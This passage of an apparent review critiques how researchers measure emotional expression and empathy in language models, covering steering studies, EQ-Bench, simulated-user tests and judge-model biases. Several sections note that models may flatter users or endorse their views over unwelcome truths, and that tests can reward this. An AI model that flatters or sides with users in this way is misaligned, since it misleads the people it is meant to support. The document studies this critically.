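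When Gemma continued Reddit comments, its continuations matched the comment's emotion for 38% of fearful comments and 34% of angry ones, compared with 13% of sad comments and 10% of joyful ones. Many of the other continuations were neutral. In the reply task, more than half of Gemma's replies to comments with each emotion were neutral. The other models also tended towards neutral text.

A continuation tests whether a model can sustain someone else's emotion, so a drift from anger to neutral is a plausible sign of weak expression. But a reply without instructions mostly reflects the model's default tone, so a calm answer to an angry post about an oil company doesn't show that the model can't write an angry reply.

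For both tasks, Xu and colleagues compared the models' texts with the original posts, but the right comparison would be with replies or continuations by other people. They selected the posts by topic rather than emotion, but any post that the classifier labels as angry is still likely to be angrier than whatever comes next. A person who continued it might also calm down after a sentence or two.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the models write with lower emotional intensity than people, particularly for anger, fear, disgust and joy. They used the classifier's probability for each emotion as a measure of its intensity, but that probability reflects how confident the classifier is, not how strong the emotion is. "I'm slightly annoyed" could get a high probability of anger because the wording is clear, while a furious but sarcastic post could get a low one. The results therefore show that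 the emotions in the models' texts were less recognisable to this classifier, but not whether they were less intense.

### Reporting a mood in numbers

In *Apathetic or Empathetic?* (2024), Huang, Lam and colleagues asked how a model would feel in different situations. They collected 428 that psychologists had used to study eight negative emotions, including anger, guilt and jealousy. In one, a boy deliberately kicks a ball at you and everybody laughs.

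The model first fills in a standard mood questionnaire with ten positive items, such as "excited", and ten negative ones, such as "upset". It rates each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each range from 10 to 50. It then has to imagine being in the situation and fill in the questionnaire again. For comparison, 1,266 people did the same with some of the situations. The "after" scores below are the starting score plus the average change.

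| | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | 23.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 29.3 |

GPT-4's positive score dropped by 27.6 points, compared with 5.1 for people. GPT-4 looks far more emotional by this measure almost entirely because its score started higher. Before the situation, it gave nearly every positive item the maximum and every negative item the minimum. Afterwards, its positive score was almost the same as people's.

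The models replied only with numbers, as the prompt required, so this is a self-report and not a test of expressive writing. A model's rating for "upset" doesn't show how well it can write about being upset. The task is closer to a comprehension test, because the model can answer by predicting how someone would feel, as in SECEU. As with the GECo tests, the questions may measure something different in people, who have a real mood to report.

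In one group of situations, the test-taker buys something and then finds out that an acquaintance got it much cheaper. People's moods got worse, but all the models reported fewer negative feelings than before. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models don't feel jealous. A simpler explanation is that the models gave the polite answer, which is to be pleased for the acquaintance.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the situations affected what GPT-3.5 turbo wrote. They asked it to describe various demographic groups and counted refusals, which they treated as a sign of toxic content. It never refused when given no situation, but refused 12.5% of the time after positive situations and 29.5% after negative ones. This suggests that emotional context changes a model's behaviour, but refusals are weak evidence of how well the model can express anger or fear.

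### Do models avoid negative emotions?

Several studies have found that models write more positively than people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compared generated posts about disability with real ones from Reddit. The generated posts were mostly positive, while 53% of the real ones were negative. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), models answered questions in the role of particular people. Their answers averaged 5.99 when scored with a dictionary that rates how happy words are, compared with 5.60 for real people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between models were more positive than human chats, although models trained to reason at length seemed somewhat closer to people.

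Some of this gap could come from the human texts. People often post on Reddit because something has gone wrong, so their posts may make life with a disability look worse than it is. The comparison of personas with real people is fairer because both answered the same questions, and the gap there is much smaller.

The skew also appears in ratings. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models play people from different cultural groups and rate emotions that concern their relationships with others. All the models favoured positive emotions over negative ones more strongly than people did. These ratings are again self-reports, so they show which feelings the models attribute to a character but not how the models would write that character.

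Replies to unhappy users are weaker evidence of expressivity. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B messages expressing ten emotions and used its internal activations to measure which emotion each reply was closest to. The closest emotion matched the user's in 85% of replies to grateful messages, but in only 10% of replies to furious messages and none of the replies to devastated ones. But the prompt told the model to act as a medical assistant, and Bollepally and colleagues point out that a calmer reply may be the right one. Matching a patient's fury shouldn't count as greater expressivity in this setting.

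*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models edited essays, they increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. Human editors usually changed either by less than 5%. So models don't always make text blander. The self-reports in *Apathetic or Empathetic?* also suggest that models don't generally avoid negative emotions, since the models in the table ended up with higher negative scores than people.

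Models also score higher on some negative emotions than others. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) described situations to three models, asked how they felt, and had GPT-4o rate how strongly the answers expressed the intended emotion. Before any steering, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80 out of 100 for joy and 78 for fear, but 65 for anger, 60 for sadness and 55 for disgust. The other two models had a similar pattern. A simple preference for positive language can't explain these scores, because fear scored almost as high as joy. GPT-4o may also have rated some emotions more strictly than others, or the situations meant to cause disgust may have evoked it less strongly than the joyful situations evoked joy.

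Yong and colleagues blame the flattened emotions on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people prefer. This is plausible because people may prefer a chatbot that sounds calm and pleasant. But the experiments don't test this explanation, since they don't compare models before and after this training.

There is decent evidence that models often write more positively than people when not asked for a particular emotion. The evidence that they can't write negative emotions when asked is much weaker.

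### Prompting the model to think about feelings first

The simplest way to make a model more expressive is to change the prompt. An early attempt is the emotional chain of thought that Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Emotional Generation Capability of Large Language Models via Emotional Chain-of-Thought*, designed for conversations. Before replying, the model has to go through five steps:

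1. Describe the context of the conversation.
2. Identify the listener's emotions and explain them.
3. Identify the speaker's emotions and explain them.
4. Consider how to respond with empathy.
5. Consider how the response will affect the listener.

The prompt also includes guidelines written by experts. GPT-3.5 scored the final replies on four criteria, with a maximum total of 40 points. On a set of emotional support conversations, the steps raised Llama 2 13B's score from 24.5 to 36.5 and GPT-4's from 33.5 to 36.7. The human replies in the dataset scored 30.3.

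The steps, guidelines and scoring criteria all draw on the psychologist Daniel Goleman's theory of emotional intelligence, so the higher scores could mean that the replies were better or only that they matched the criteria more closely. The criteria also reward considerate replies, which isn't the same as rewarding the expression of a requested emotion, so a perfect portrayal of a spiteful character would probably score badly.

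### Steering models towards stronger emotion

The 2026 steering studies aim for finer control than a prompt allows. The basic operation is:

new activation = old activation + strength × emotion vector

The emotion vector is the direction that separates the chosen emotion from other text, and the strength works like a volume knob.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used human readers to test whether style vectors can control the emotion in a model's text. They built a vector for each of Ekman's six emotions from GoEmotions comments and steered a version of Llama 3 8B at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. In total, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the text's emotional intensity and comprehensibility.

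Moderate steering, at a strength of about 0.15, made the emotions in the text more intense while keeping it comprehensible. The effect varied a lot between emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the ratings depended on steering strength, disgust scored 0.62, fear 0.54 and surprise 0.04.

Human ratings are particularly valuable here because the available classifiers are weak. Diallo and colleagues also used a classifier, apparently the same one as in Xu and colleagues' climate study, that gets only 66% of a balanced test set right. The large effect for disgust shows that a model can express at least one strongly negative emotion in a way readers notice. But Diallo and colleagues chose an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 because it responded better to steering, and an ordinary chat model may be harder to push towards disgust.

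Yong and colleagues built their vectors differently. For each of eight emotions, they wrote 160 situations and used half to find the vector and half to test it. One test situation is an argument with a partner who has spent much of the couple's emergency fund. The model answered each situation once neutrally and once emotionally, and the vector came from the differences between the two sets of activations. (The method is slightly odd, because it subtracts each emotion's average difference, which other steering methods use as the emotion vector itself.)

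GPT-4o rated the intensity of each answer from 0 to 100. Its instructions described 41 to 60 as "noticeable emotion" and 81 to 100 as very strong and unmistakable. To check the ratings, two people scored a sample of the answers. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.83 between the two people. Agreement was highest for surprise (0.89) and lowest for sadness (0.57), so the results for sadness are the least certain.

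The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the eight emotions. Both similarity columns compare the steered answer with the unsteered one. The first uses a program that measures similarity of meaning, and the second uses GPT-4o's judgement.

| Steering strength | Emotional intensity | Similarity of meaning (program, 0–1) | Similarity of meaning (GPT-4o, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 1.00 | 100 |
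| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 | 76.8 |

The strongest steering raised disgust from 55 to 78 and sadness from 60 to 75, but it also changed the meaning the most. The real loss of meaning is probably smaller than it looks, because the first row compares the unsteered answer with itself, so its similarity is perfect by definition. The models generated their answers with some randomness, so even two unsteered answers to the same question would differ. At a strength of 5, the emotion hardly changed but the similarity had already fallen to 0.92, which suggests that much of that drop was ordinary variation.

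Yong and colleagues used 500 psychological counselling questions to test whether steering makes a model less helpful. A small added network chose the emotion and its strength for each question. A judge model's score for emotional richness rose from 66 to 79 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 58 to 70 for Llama 3.1 8B, while scores for completeness and professionalism changed by less than two points. No clients or counsellors rated the replies, and each test was a single question and answer, so the study couldn't show whether the style would become tiresome or upsetting over a longer conversation.

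The scoring also treats more emotion as better. To get more than 80 points for emotional expressiveness, a counselling reply had to be "extremely intense, clear, and impossible to ignore". That would suit a tragic monologue, but someone who has just described feeling empty may prefer a quieter reply. The test shows that steering can increase intensity, but to measure whether the intensity is suitable, it would also have to take points off for too much emotion.

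### Recognisable emotion in unnatural writing

A scoring rule that rewards clear emotion can also push a model towards stating it. In Yong and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o, the example of a strongly sad answer, which gets 85 out of 100, is "I feel a deep sense of loss and sorrow." Most people would recognise the sadness, but a grieving person might be more likely to mention that they still set the table for two.

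*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) used a somewhat better question, asking a judge model whether the style of a text matched the emotion, based on tone and not on whether the events were good or bad. This distinguishes writing that sounds sad from writing that only describes sad events, such as a police report about a death. But the judge answers only yes or no, and an exaggerated imitation of sadness would pass as easily as a believable one.

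Readers' approval doesn't show that a text is natural either. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated replies to 101 Reddit posts from users seeking support. Replies from three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, while replies from people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71. But as the title suggests, the models' replies tended to follow a template. A reader who sees only one reply may find it warm and sincere, but can't tell whether the model writes nearly the same one to everybody.

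*DSIPA* (2026) tries to detect generated text by having a model rewrite a text in a neutral tone and measuring how much the sentiment changes. Human texts changed more than generated ones. The generated texts may have had less emotion to remove, or their emotional wording may have been more uniform. Either way, a program could find a difference in how people and models express emotion, but an ordinary reader might not notice it.

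## Conversations scored by a judge model

The first EQ-Bench tested whether a model could rate the emotions in a finished dialogue, such as how dismissive one speaker felt, but not what the model would say to the other speaker. Parks and colleagues criticise this narrow focus because such ratings don't show whether a system's own replies are safe or helpful over time, which researchers can test only by letting the model reply.

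People can grade the replies, but that is slow and expensive when a test covers dozens of models, so many recent tests use a judge model. In 2023 Paech was wary of this approach because he thought the scores would reflect the judge's limits and biases, but by 2025 he had adopted it for EQ-Bench 3.

### Grading a single reply

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a scheme for grading replies that people write on mental health forums. It covers three ways of expressing empathy and grades each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples in the table all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

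| Way of expressing empathy | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: showing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: showing an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: asking about feelings the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

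A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", gets 0 on all three measures of empathy: emotional reaction, exploration and interpretation. Eight trained crowd workers graded 10,143 replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer support platform, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.69. Only 6% of the replies had a strong emotional reaction, 15% a strong exploration and 26% a strong interpretation.

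The scheme makes a vague quality fairly easy to grade, but it is easy to satisfy. A reply that joined the three strong examples would earn full marks, and a chatbot could send it to anyone who mentioned an anxiety attack. A strong interpretation can also describe a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks oneself, which would be untrue from a chatbot. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that programs trained to predict these grades tend to ignore the original post, so they may not detect when a warm reply doesn't fit.

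EPITOME measures the empathy a reply expresses, which may differ from the empathy its reader perceives. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask the people seeking support how empathic they found the replies, because asking them is difficult and carries ethical risks. They found that more empathic replies on TalkLife tended to get more positive feedback, which is some evidence that the grades reflect something people value.

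*EmotionQueen* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test scored by a judge model. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 short statements from imaginary users, and 11 models replied to them. GPT-4 then gave each reply two marks, each 0 or 1, for recognising what mattered in the statement and for responding with empathy. The table shows the percentage of replies that got a 1 on each mark.

| Task | What a good reply does | GPT-3.5, recognition | GPT-3.5, empathy | Llama 2 70B, empathy |
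|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key event | Asks about a sick mother, not the trip to the supermarket | 98% | 81% | 97% |
| Mixed events | Responds to both a promotion and the move it requires | 93% | 28% | 65% |
| Implicit emotion | Responds to the feeling behind the statement | 100% | 22% | 93% |
| Intention | Offers specific help to someone thinking of changing jobs | 100% | 69% | 100% |

Most of the models scored so high on recognition that only the empathy marks could separate them. Models with higher recognition marks also tended to get higher empathy marks, though good recognition didn't guarantee a good response. Across the 11 models' overall scores, the correlation between the two marks is 0.88, or 0.74 without BLOOM-7B, which was by far the weakest on both. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two marks have almost no correlation.

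The standard for a good response also changes from task to task. Two tasks use the example "I've been busy with work all day." In the implicit emotion task, the example reply asks whether the user feels overwhelmed, while in the intention task it asks whether the user has eaten and offers to order takeaway. Either reply might be kind, but a model has no way to determine which one will score well. Three psychology students also marked some of the replies, but Chen and colleagues replaced the statements the students disagreed on, so this check left out the most debatable cases.

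### From scenario to mark in EQ-Bench 3

Paech's EQ-Bench 3 has 45 scenarios. Most are role-plays with pre-written prompts for three turns. In others, the model reads a transcript and analyses what is going on between the people in it.

EQ-Bench's *EQBench3 Report* on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, includes a role-play about thefts from an office lunchroom. The model plays an employee who has young children, needs the job, and suspects a colleague of shifting the blame onto them. At each turn, the model must write about 400 words on its character's private thoughts and feelings, 300 on what the other person thinks and feels, and 300 on what its character does and says.

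1. The boss seems to suspect the employee. O4-mini asks for a private meeting and suggests a sign-in sheet.
2. Months later, the thefts continue, and a friend reveals that she has been covering the losses with her own money. O4-mini offers to repay her and proposes a shared kitchen fund.
3. The boss accuses the employee outright and offers to drop the matter in return for a confession and payment. O4-mini refuses to confess but offers ten dollars as a gesture of goodwill.

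In a final debrief, the model reviews its own performance. O4-mini wrote that it should have kept a record of the thefts and gone to human resources earlier.

The judge, by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reads the transcript and gives marks from 0 to 20 on a rubric of several criteria, such as empathy and emotional reasoning. The benchmark converts these marks to a score out of 100. O4-mini scored 87.5 on the lunchroom scenario. In the judge's assessment, it did well at balancing honesty against keeping the job, but responded too slowly to the friend's resentment and was too conciliatory with the boss.

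The judge also called the debrief particularly strong, so a model can apparently make up for a weak performance by criticising it well, even though a friend in real life would hear only the replies. More worryingly, the judge praised o4-mini's "internal thoughts", but the published transcript contains only the replies and the debrief. Either the report omits the private sections, or the judge gave credit for something o4-mini never wrote.

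The fixed script causes a different problem, because its lines stay the same whatever the model replies. In another scenario, a friend describes gory fantasies about hurting her awful boss. O4-mini sympathised but suggested kickboxing or a letter to human resources, and its replies scored only 55.8. The friend eventually complained, "I feel like I'm talking to an alien." The complaint fits those replies, but a model that had joked along with her from the start would have received it too.

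Scores on this scale also depend heavily on the judge, so a score means little unless we know which model awarded it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports EQ-Bench 3 scores for CARE, a method of training models to give emotional support. One CARE model scored 59.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 37.7 with GPT-5.5. It beat a model trained with a rival method under both judges, but the rival model's score from Gemini, 51.9, was well above the CARE model's score from GPT-5.5.

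### What an Elo rating means

EQ-Bench 3 has a second scoring method, in which the judge reads two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better and by how much. According to the EQ-Bench documentation, this distinguishes models, especially the strongest ones, much better than the rubric does, but costs $10 to $20 per model in judging fees instead of about $1.50. The judge sees shortened transcripts, so that longer answers have less of an advantage.

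The EQ-Bench website lists eight criteria for these comparisons:

- demonstrated empathy
- practical emotional intelligence
- depth of insight
- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
- suitable validation or challenge
- tailoring the message to the audience
- overall emotional intelligence

The leaderboard also shows how warm, assertive or moralising each model is, but these marks don't affect its rating.

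The results of the comparisons determine each model's Elo rating. On the usual scale, the ratings of models A and B predict how often A will win:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 25 points, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), or 54%. If A leads by 382 points, the chance is 90%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
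| 25 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 382 | 90% |

In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by a fixed number multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected result. If that number is 20, a player rated 25 points above their opponent gains 9.3 points for a win (20 × 0.464) and loses 10.7 for a defeat, because the defeat was slightly less likely. EQ-Bench instead finds the set of ratings that best fits all the comparisons. According to its website, it does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the formula above. According to its documentation, it uses TrueSkill, a related method that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

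The percentages are only approximate for EQ-Bench, because the size of each win affects the ratings. EQ-Bench also adjusts the ratings before publishing them, which lowered o4-mini's from 1528.5 to 1282.6. So a rating is only useful for comparing models, and small gaps mean very little. Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 1586, and Grok 4.1, at 1585, are effectively tied.

A rating also can't show whether any of the models is good enough. If every model on the leaderboard gave bad advice to a grieving person, one of them would still come first. And a large lead can come from a small difference in quality. If one model's replies were always very slightly better, a consistent judge would prefer them nearly every time, and the formula would turn this into a lead of hundreds of points. Recording the size of each win should reduce this problem if the judge estimates the sizes well.

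Lv and colleagues chose Elo ratings for the replies in FACET because a judge's scores can be inconsistent and drift over time, whereas a direct comparison only requires the judge to rank two replies. They also hid the models' names, showed each pair in both orders, and required long replies to win by a larger margin.

### Simulated users whose mood changes

Scripted user messages can't show whether a reply made things better or worse, because the next message is the same either way. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a language model play the user. In this method, called SAGE, the "sentient agent" is simply a model that keeps a running score of how its character feels.

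Each character has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. After every reply from the tested model, the simulator answers a series of questions about how the character would react, updates the mood score and writes down the character's private thoughts. It then writes the character's next message to match that mood and those thoughts. The tested model's result is the final mood score, averaged over 100 conversations. The simulator was usually DeepSeek-V3.

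The table shows some of the results, together with scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers.

| Model | Average final mood | Conversations that ended below 10 | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 4 | 1408 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 13 | 1363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 25 | 1439 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 19 | 1301 |
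| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 31.8 | 51 | 1265 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.1 | 70 | 1257 |

Models that people preferred in general also tended to leave the simulated user in a better mood. Across all 18 models, the two scores correlate at 0.69. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that social skill is "orthogonal to generic helpfulness", meaning unrelated to it, although some models did rank very differently on the two lists.

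As evidence that the mood score is valid, Zhang and colleagues report that it correlates at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about the quality of counselling relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of the replies. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a counsellor or client, filled in the questionnaire based on the simulated user's thoughts, and it also rated the replies. Since DeepSeek-V3 was normally the simulator as well, the high correlations mostly show that it was consistent with itself.

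Two other checks are more convincing. In the first, three other models each played the user, and the rankings of ten tested models correlated at 0.84 to 0.94. In the second, four annotators read 100 excerpts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator gets the direction of a mood change right, but the leaderboard also depends on the size of the changes, which the annotators didn't estimate.

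Another limitation is that a language model wrote the rules for how the simulated user in each scenario would react to different kinds of reply. A high score therefore shows that the tested model's replies suit those rules, but a real person might have reacted differently. A test that rewards improving someone's mood could also favour flattery over an unwelcome truth.

*EIBench* also uses simulated users but covers a broader set of situations. In some of its 2,222 scenarios, the model has to comfort someone, as in SAGE. In others, it has to stay warm but firm under pressure, regain a user's trust after making a mistake, or start a conversation and build rapport. A model that gave in to every demand might please the user but would fail the scenarios that require firmness.

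The choice of judge remains important in longer conversations. *MICA* (2026) describes EMPA, a test with 30 private cases in which a model has up to 45 turns to calm a simulated user. The model fails if the user's emotional state gets worse for five turns in a row. The CARE study ran EMPA with three judges to compare CARE with a model trained by the method from *MICA*.

| Judge | CARE | MICA | CARE's lead |
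|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.8 | 52.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 28.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.4 | 25.4 | 13.0 |

All three judges preferred CARE, but they disagreed about whether it had nearly perfected the task or mostly failed at it.

### A companion test based on attachment theory

Some chatbot users want a friend or partner more than a counsellor. Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) studied this role in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* using adult attachment theory, which describes how people behave in close relationships. The theory has two scales, anxiety about rejection and avoidance of closeness. People low on both are called "secure", those high only on anxiety "preoccupied", those high only on avoidance "dismissing", and those high on both "fearful".

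Zhou and colleagues first asked 32 models to rate the 36 statements in a standard attachment questionnaire from 1 to 7. They classified 26 models as secure and 6 as preoccupied. Some of these labels depend on small differences around 4, the boundary between low and high scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.0 for anxiety and counts as secure, while GPT-4o averaged 4.1 and counts as preoccupied, although both models' ratings varied by about 1.4 points around those averages. As with the mood questionnaires, the answers are self-reports, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

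The second part, ECBench, tests that behaviour. Two models talk to each other as friends or a couple, in conversations about emotional support, a shared task, a conflict or a social problem. The model that started the conversation rates how understood, safe and satisfied it was, and how willing it would be to continue. Two outside judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, rate seven other qualities, such as engagement and emotional distance. All 11 ratings run from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues also told some models to adopt a particular attachment style.

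| Model | Style in the prompt | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Secure | 4.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preoccupied | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 3.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dismissing | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Dismissing | 2.31 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is far older and weaker than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it scored higher without a style prompt and highest of all with a secure one. Perhaps a good companion doesn't need much general ability. The ratings may also depend so heavily on a reassuring manner that a model's other contributions barely affect them. DeepSeek's low score with the dismissing prompt could mean that it followed the instruction better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, since a convincing dismissing partner should be a poor companion.

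The raters also disagreed about which relationship the models handled better. The participating models rated conversations between friends higher than those between couples, while the outside judges did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the participants expected more from a partner, and that the outside judges assessed only the visible quality of the replies.

Four people rated 192 of the conversations, and they agreed with one another much less than the two judge models did. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which was 0.971 for the judges and 0.579 for the people. These figures understate the difference because W depends on the number of raters. Random rankings would average 0.5 with two raters and 0.25 with four. The equivalent average rank correlations are about 0.94 for the judges and 0.44 for the people. The people ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro highest and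 the dismissing version of DeepSeek lowest among the six models they rated. This broadly fits the judges' results, though the full rankings differed.

Only two people chatted with the models themselves, both of them graduate students. Their ratings also favoured responsive models over dismissive ones.

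## Whether judges reward writing style instead of emotional skill

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "Mum's scan is on Thursday and I can't think about anything else." One model replies, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It's completely understandable to feel anxious, and your feelings are valid. Waiting for news can be incredibly hard. Try to be gentle with yourself, take some deep breaths and lean on the people who love you. You're stronger than you know." Another replies, "Thursday must feel a long way off. Are you going with her?"

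The second reply fits this person's situation, while the first would suit almost anyone with a worry. But a judge model might well score the first higher because it is longer and warmer and contains phrases that tend to do well on an empathy rubric. The first reply might also score higher because the judge read it first or belongs to the same model family as its writer. If features like these decide the result, the benchmark partly measures style.

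### Length

Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, describe a bias towards longer answers among judge models. They split an answer's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. On this account, a judge may prefer the long reply about the scan because it contains more information. That preference might be reasonable for a question about tax law, but a frightened person doesn't necessarily want more information.

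Newer judges may handle length better. Soumik (2026) tested five judge models on general tasks, and all of them preferred a concise answer to an expanded version of it. In control tests with truncated answers, they picked the better answer 92% to 100% of the time, so they weren't just favouring short text.

Length can't fully explain human ratings either. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, human replies averaged 234 words, Llama 3.1's 147 and Qwen2.5's 166, but readers found the two models' replies more empathic.

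The simplest control for length is to truncate replies, as EQ-Bench does when it compares models. This is crude because it removes whatever comes last. If a long reply ended by asking whether the person was going to the hospital too, the judge would not see the question.

A gentler control is to adjust the ratings afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for Arena, the leaderboard based on people's votes. In simplified form, the adjustment fits this equation to all the votes:

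log odds that A beats B = (A's rating − B's rating) + weight × (A's length − B's length)

The weight measures how much voters favour length in general, so the ratings reflect the preferences that length doesn't explain. The version LMSYS applied also adjusts for formatting, and it changed the rankings. But Arena warns that the analysis is observational. If better answers also tend to be longer, the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias.

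The same difficulty appears in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 to answer Reddit posts as a friend or as a therapist. Two judge models rated the therapist's replies as more soothing, but the difference was no longer reliable after adjusting for length. The longer replies may have been more comforting, or the judges may have rewarded length itself.

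### Order of presentation

In RP-Bench, a community benchmark for role-play, a judge model compared 168 pairs of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. The winner changed in 64% of the pairs. Coin tosses would change the winner in only 50%, so the judge must often have been choosing a position instead of a response. A judge that ignored the text and picked one position 76% of the time would produce the same result.

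Other judges are much less sensitive to order. Soumik tested five judges and measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in each. RP-Bench's judge may have been unusually biased, or the pairs it compared may have been closer in quality, which would make order more likely to affect the result.

Position bias is the easiest confound to fix. Researchers can show judges each pair in both orders, as Lv and colleagues did for FACET, and count a win only when the same response wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and can leave little data. In the RP-Bench test, only about 60 of the 168 pairs had a consistent winner.

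### Stock phrases

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* divides models' sympathetic replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation and advice, and looks for a common sequence. The template may begin with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It alternates between paraphrasing the problem and validating the person's feelings, then moves on to advice and information, often with more validation or encouragement in between.

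| Writers | Replies that match the template |
|---|---|
| Three models, first set | 83–90% |
| Paid writers with a background in psychology | 40% |
| Three newer models, second set | 60–83% |
| Reddit users | 6% |

The researchers developed the template on the first set, so the second is the fairer test. But the 6% for Reddit users partly reflects the Reddit habit of sharing something about one's own life, a tactic that isn't in the template. Reddit users did this in 68% of their replies, compared with 17% for the paid writers and none for the first three models.

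The researchers suggest that the template explains why readers like the models' replies so much. That is plausible, but the replies could also be better in other ways. The most direct test would be to rewrite one reply in several styles, with and without the stock phrases, and see whether its score changes. This would isolate the effect of style better than a statistical adjustment because the advice and facts would stay the same.

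Wording seems to affect judge models' judgments a great deal. Soumik found a style bias of 0.76 to 0.92 in the five judges, far larger than their position bias. The tasks were general, so the effect could be larger or smaller for emotional support.

Rewriting a reply can only partly separate style from emotional skill, because "I'm so sorry" is part of the message when the purpose is to comfort someone. Another useful check would be to keep the reply and change the message it answers. If the long reply about the scan scored just as well under a post about a job interview, the judge would clearly be giving little weight to whether the reply fits the post.

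### Warmth and agreement

Arena voters tend to prefer answers with a positive tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a model classified the tone of chatbots' answers, and "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone, emojis and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun, so voters don't always reward cheerfulness. Better answers may also tend to be more positive, a weakness this adjustment shares with the one for length.

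In emotional support, warmth is easy to confuse with agreement. If someone is upset that a colleague ignored their message, a reply can soothe them ("That sounds hurtful"), offer another view ("Could she have missed it?") or endorse theirs ("She obviously did it on purpose"). Chi and colleagues scored these behaviours separately in about 9,000 replies. Both the friend and therapist versions were more soothing than GPT-5.6's default replies, but the friend version endorsed the user's view more and questioned it less, while the therapist version endorsed it less and questioned it more.

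Ordinary readers mostly didn't reward or penalise this difference. When 94 American adults rated the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the default version averaged 2.73, the friend version 2.87 and the therapist version 2.78. By majority vote, they detected only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators both marked. A benchmark that only compares how helpful replies are could therefore miss a model's tendency to take the user's side.

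Benchmarks can avoid confusing warmth with endorsement of the user's view by asking judges about each separately, and judge models seem reasonably good at this. For endorsement, the two judges' agreement with the average of the clinical annotators (kappa) was 0.63 and 0.65. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.40, so the average is itself an unreliable reference. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since a user who thinks a colleague did something on purpose may be right.

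### What happens when developers train for warmth

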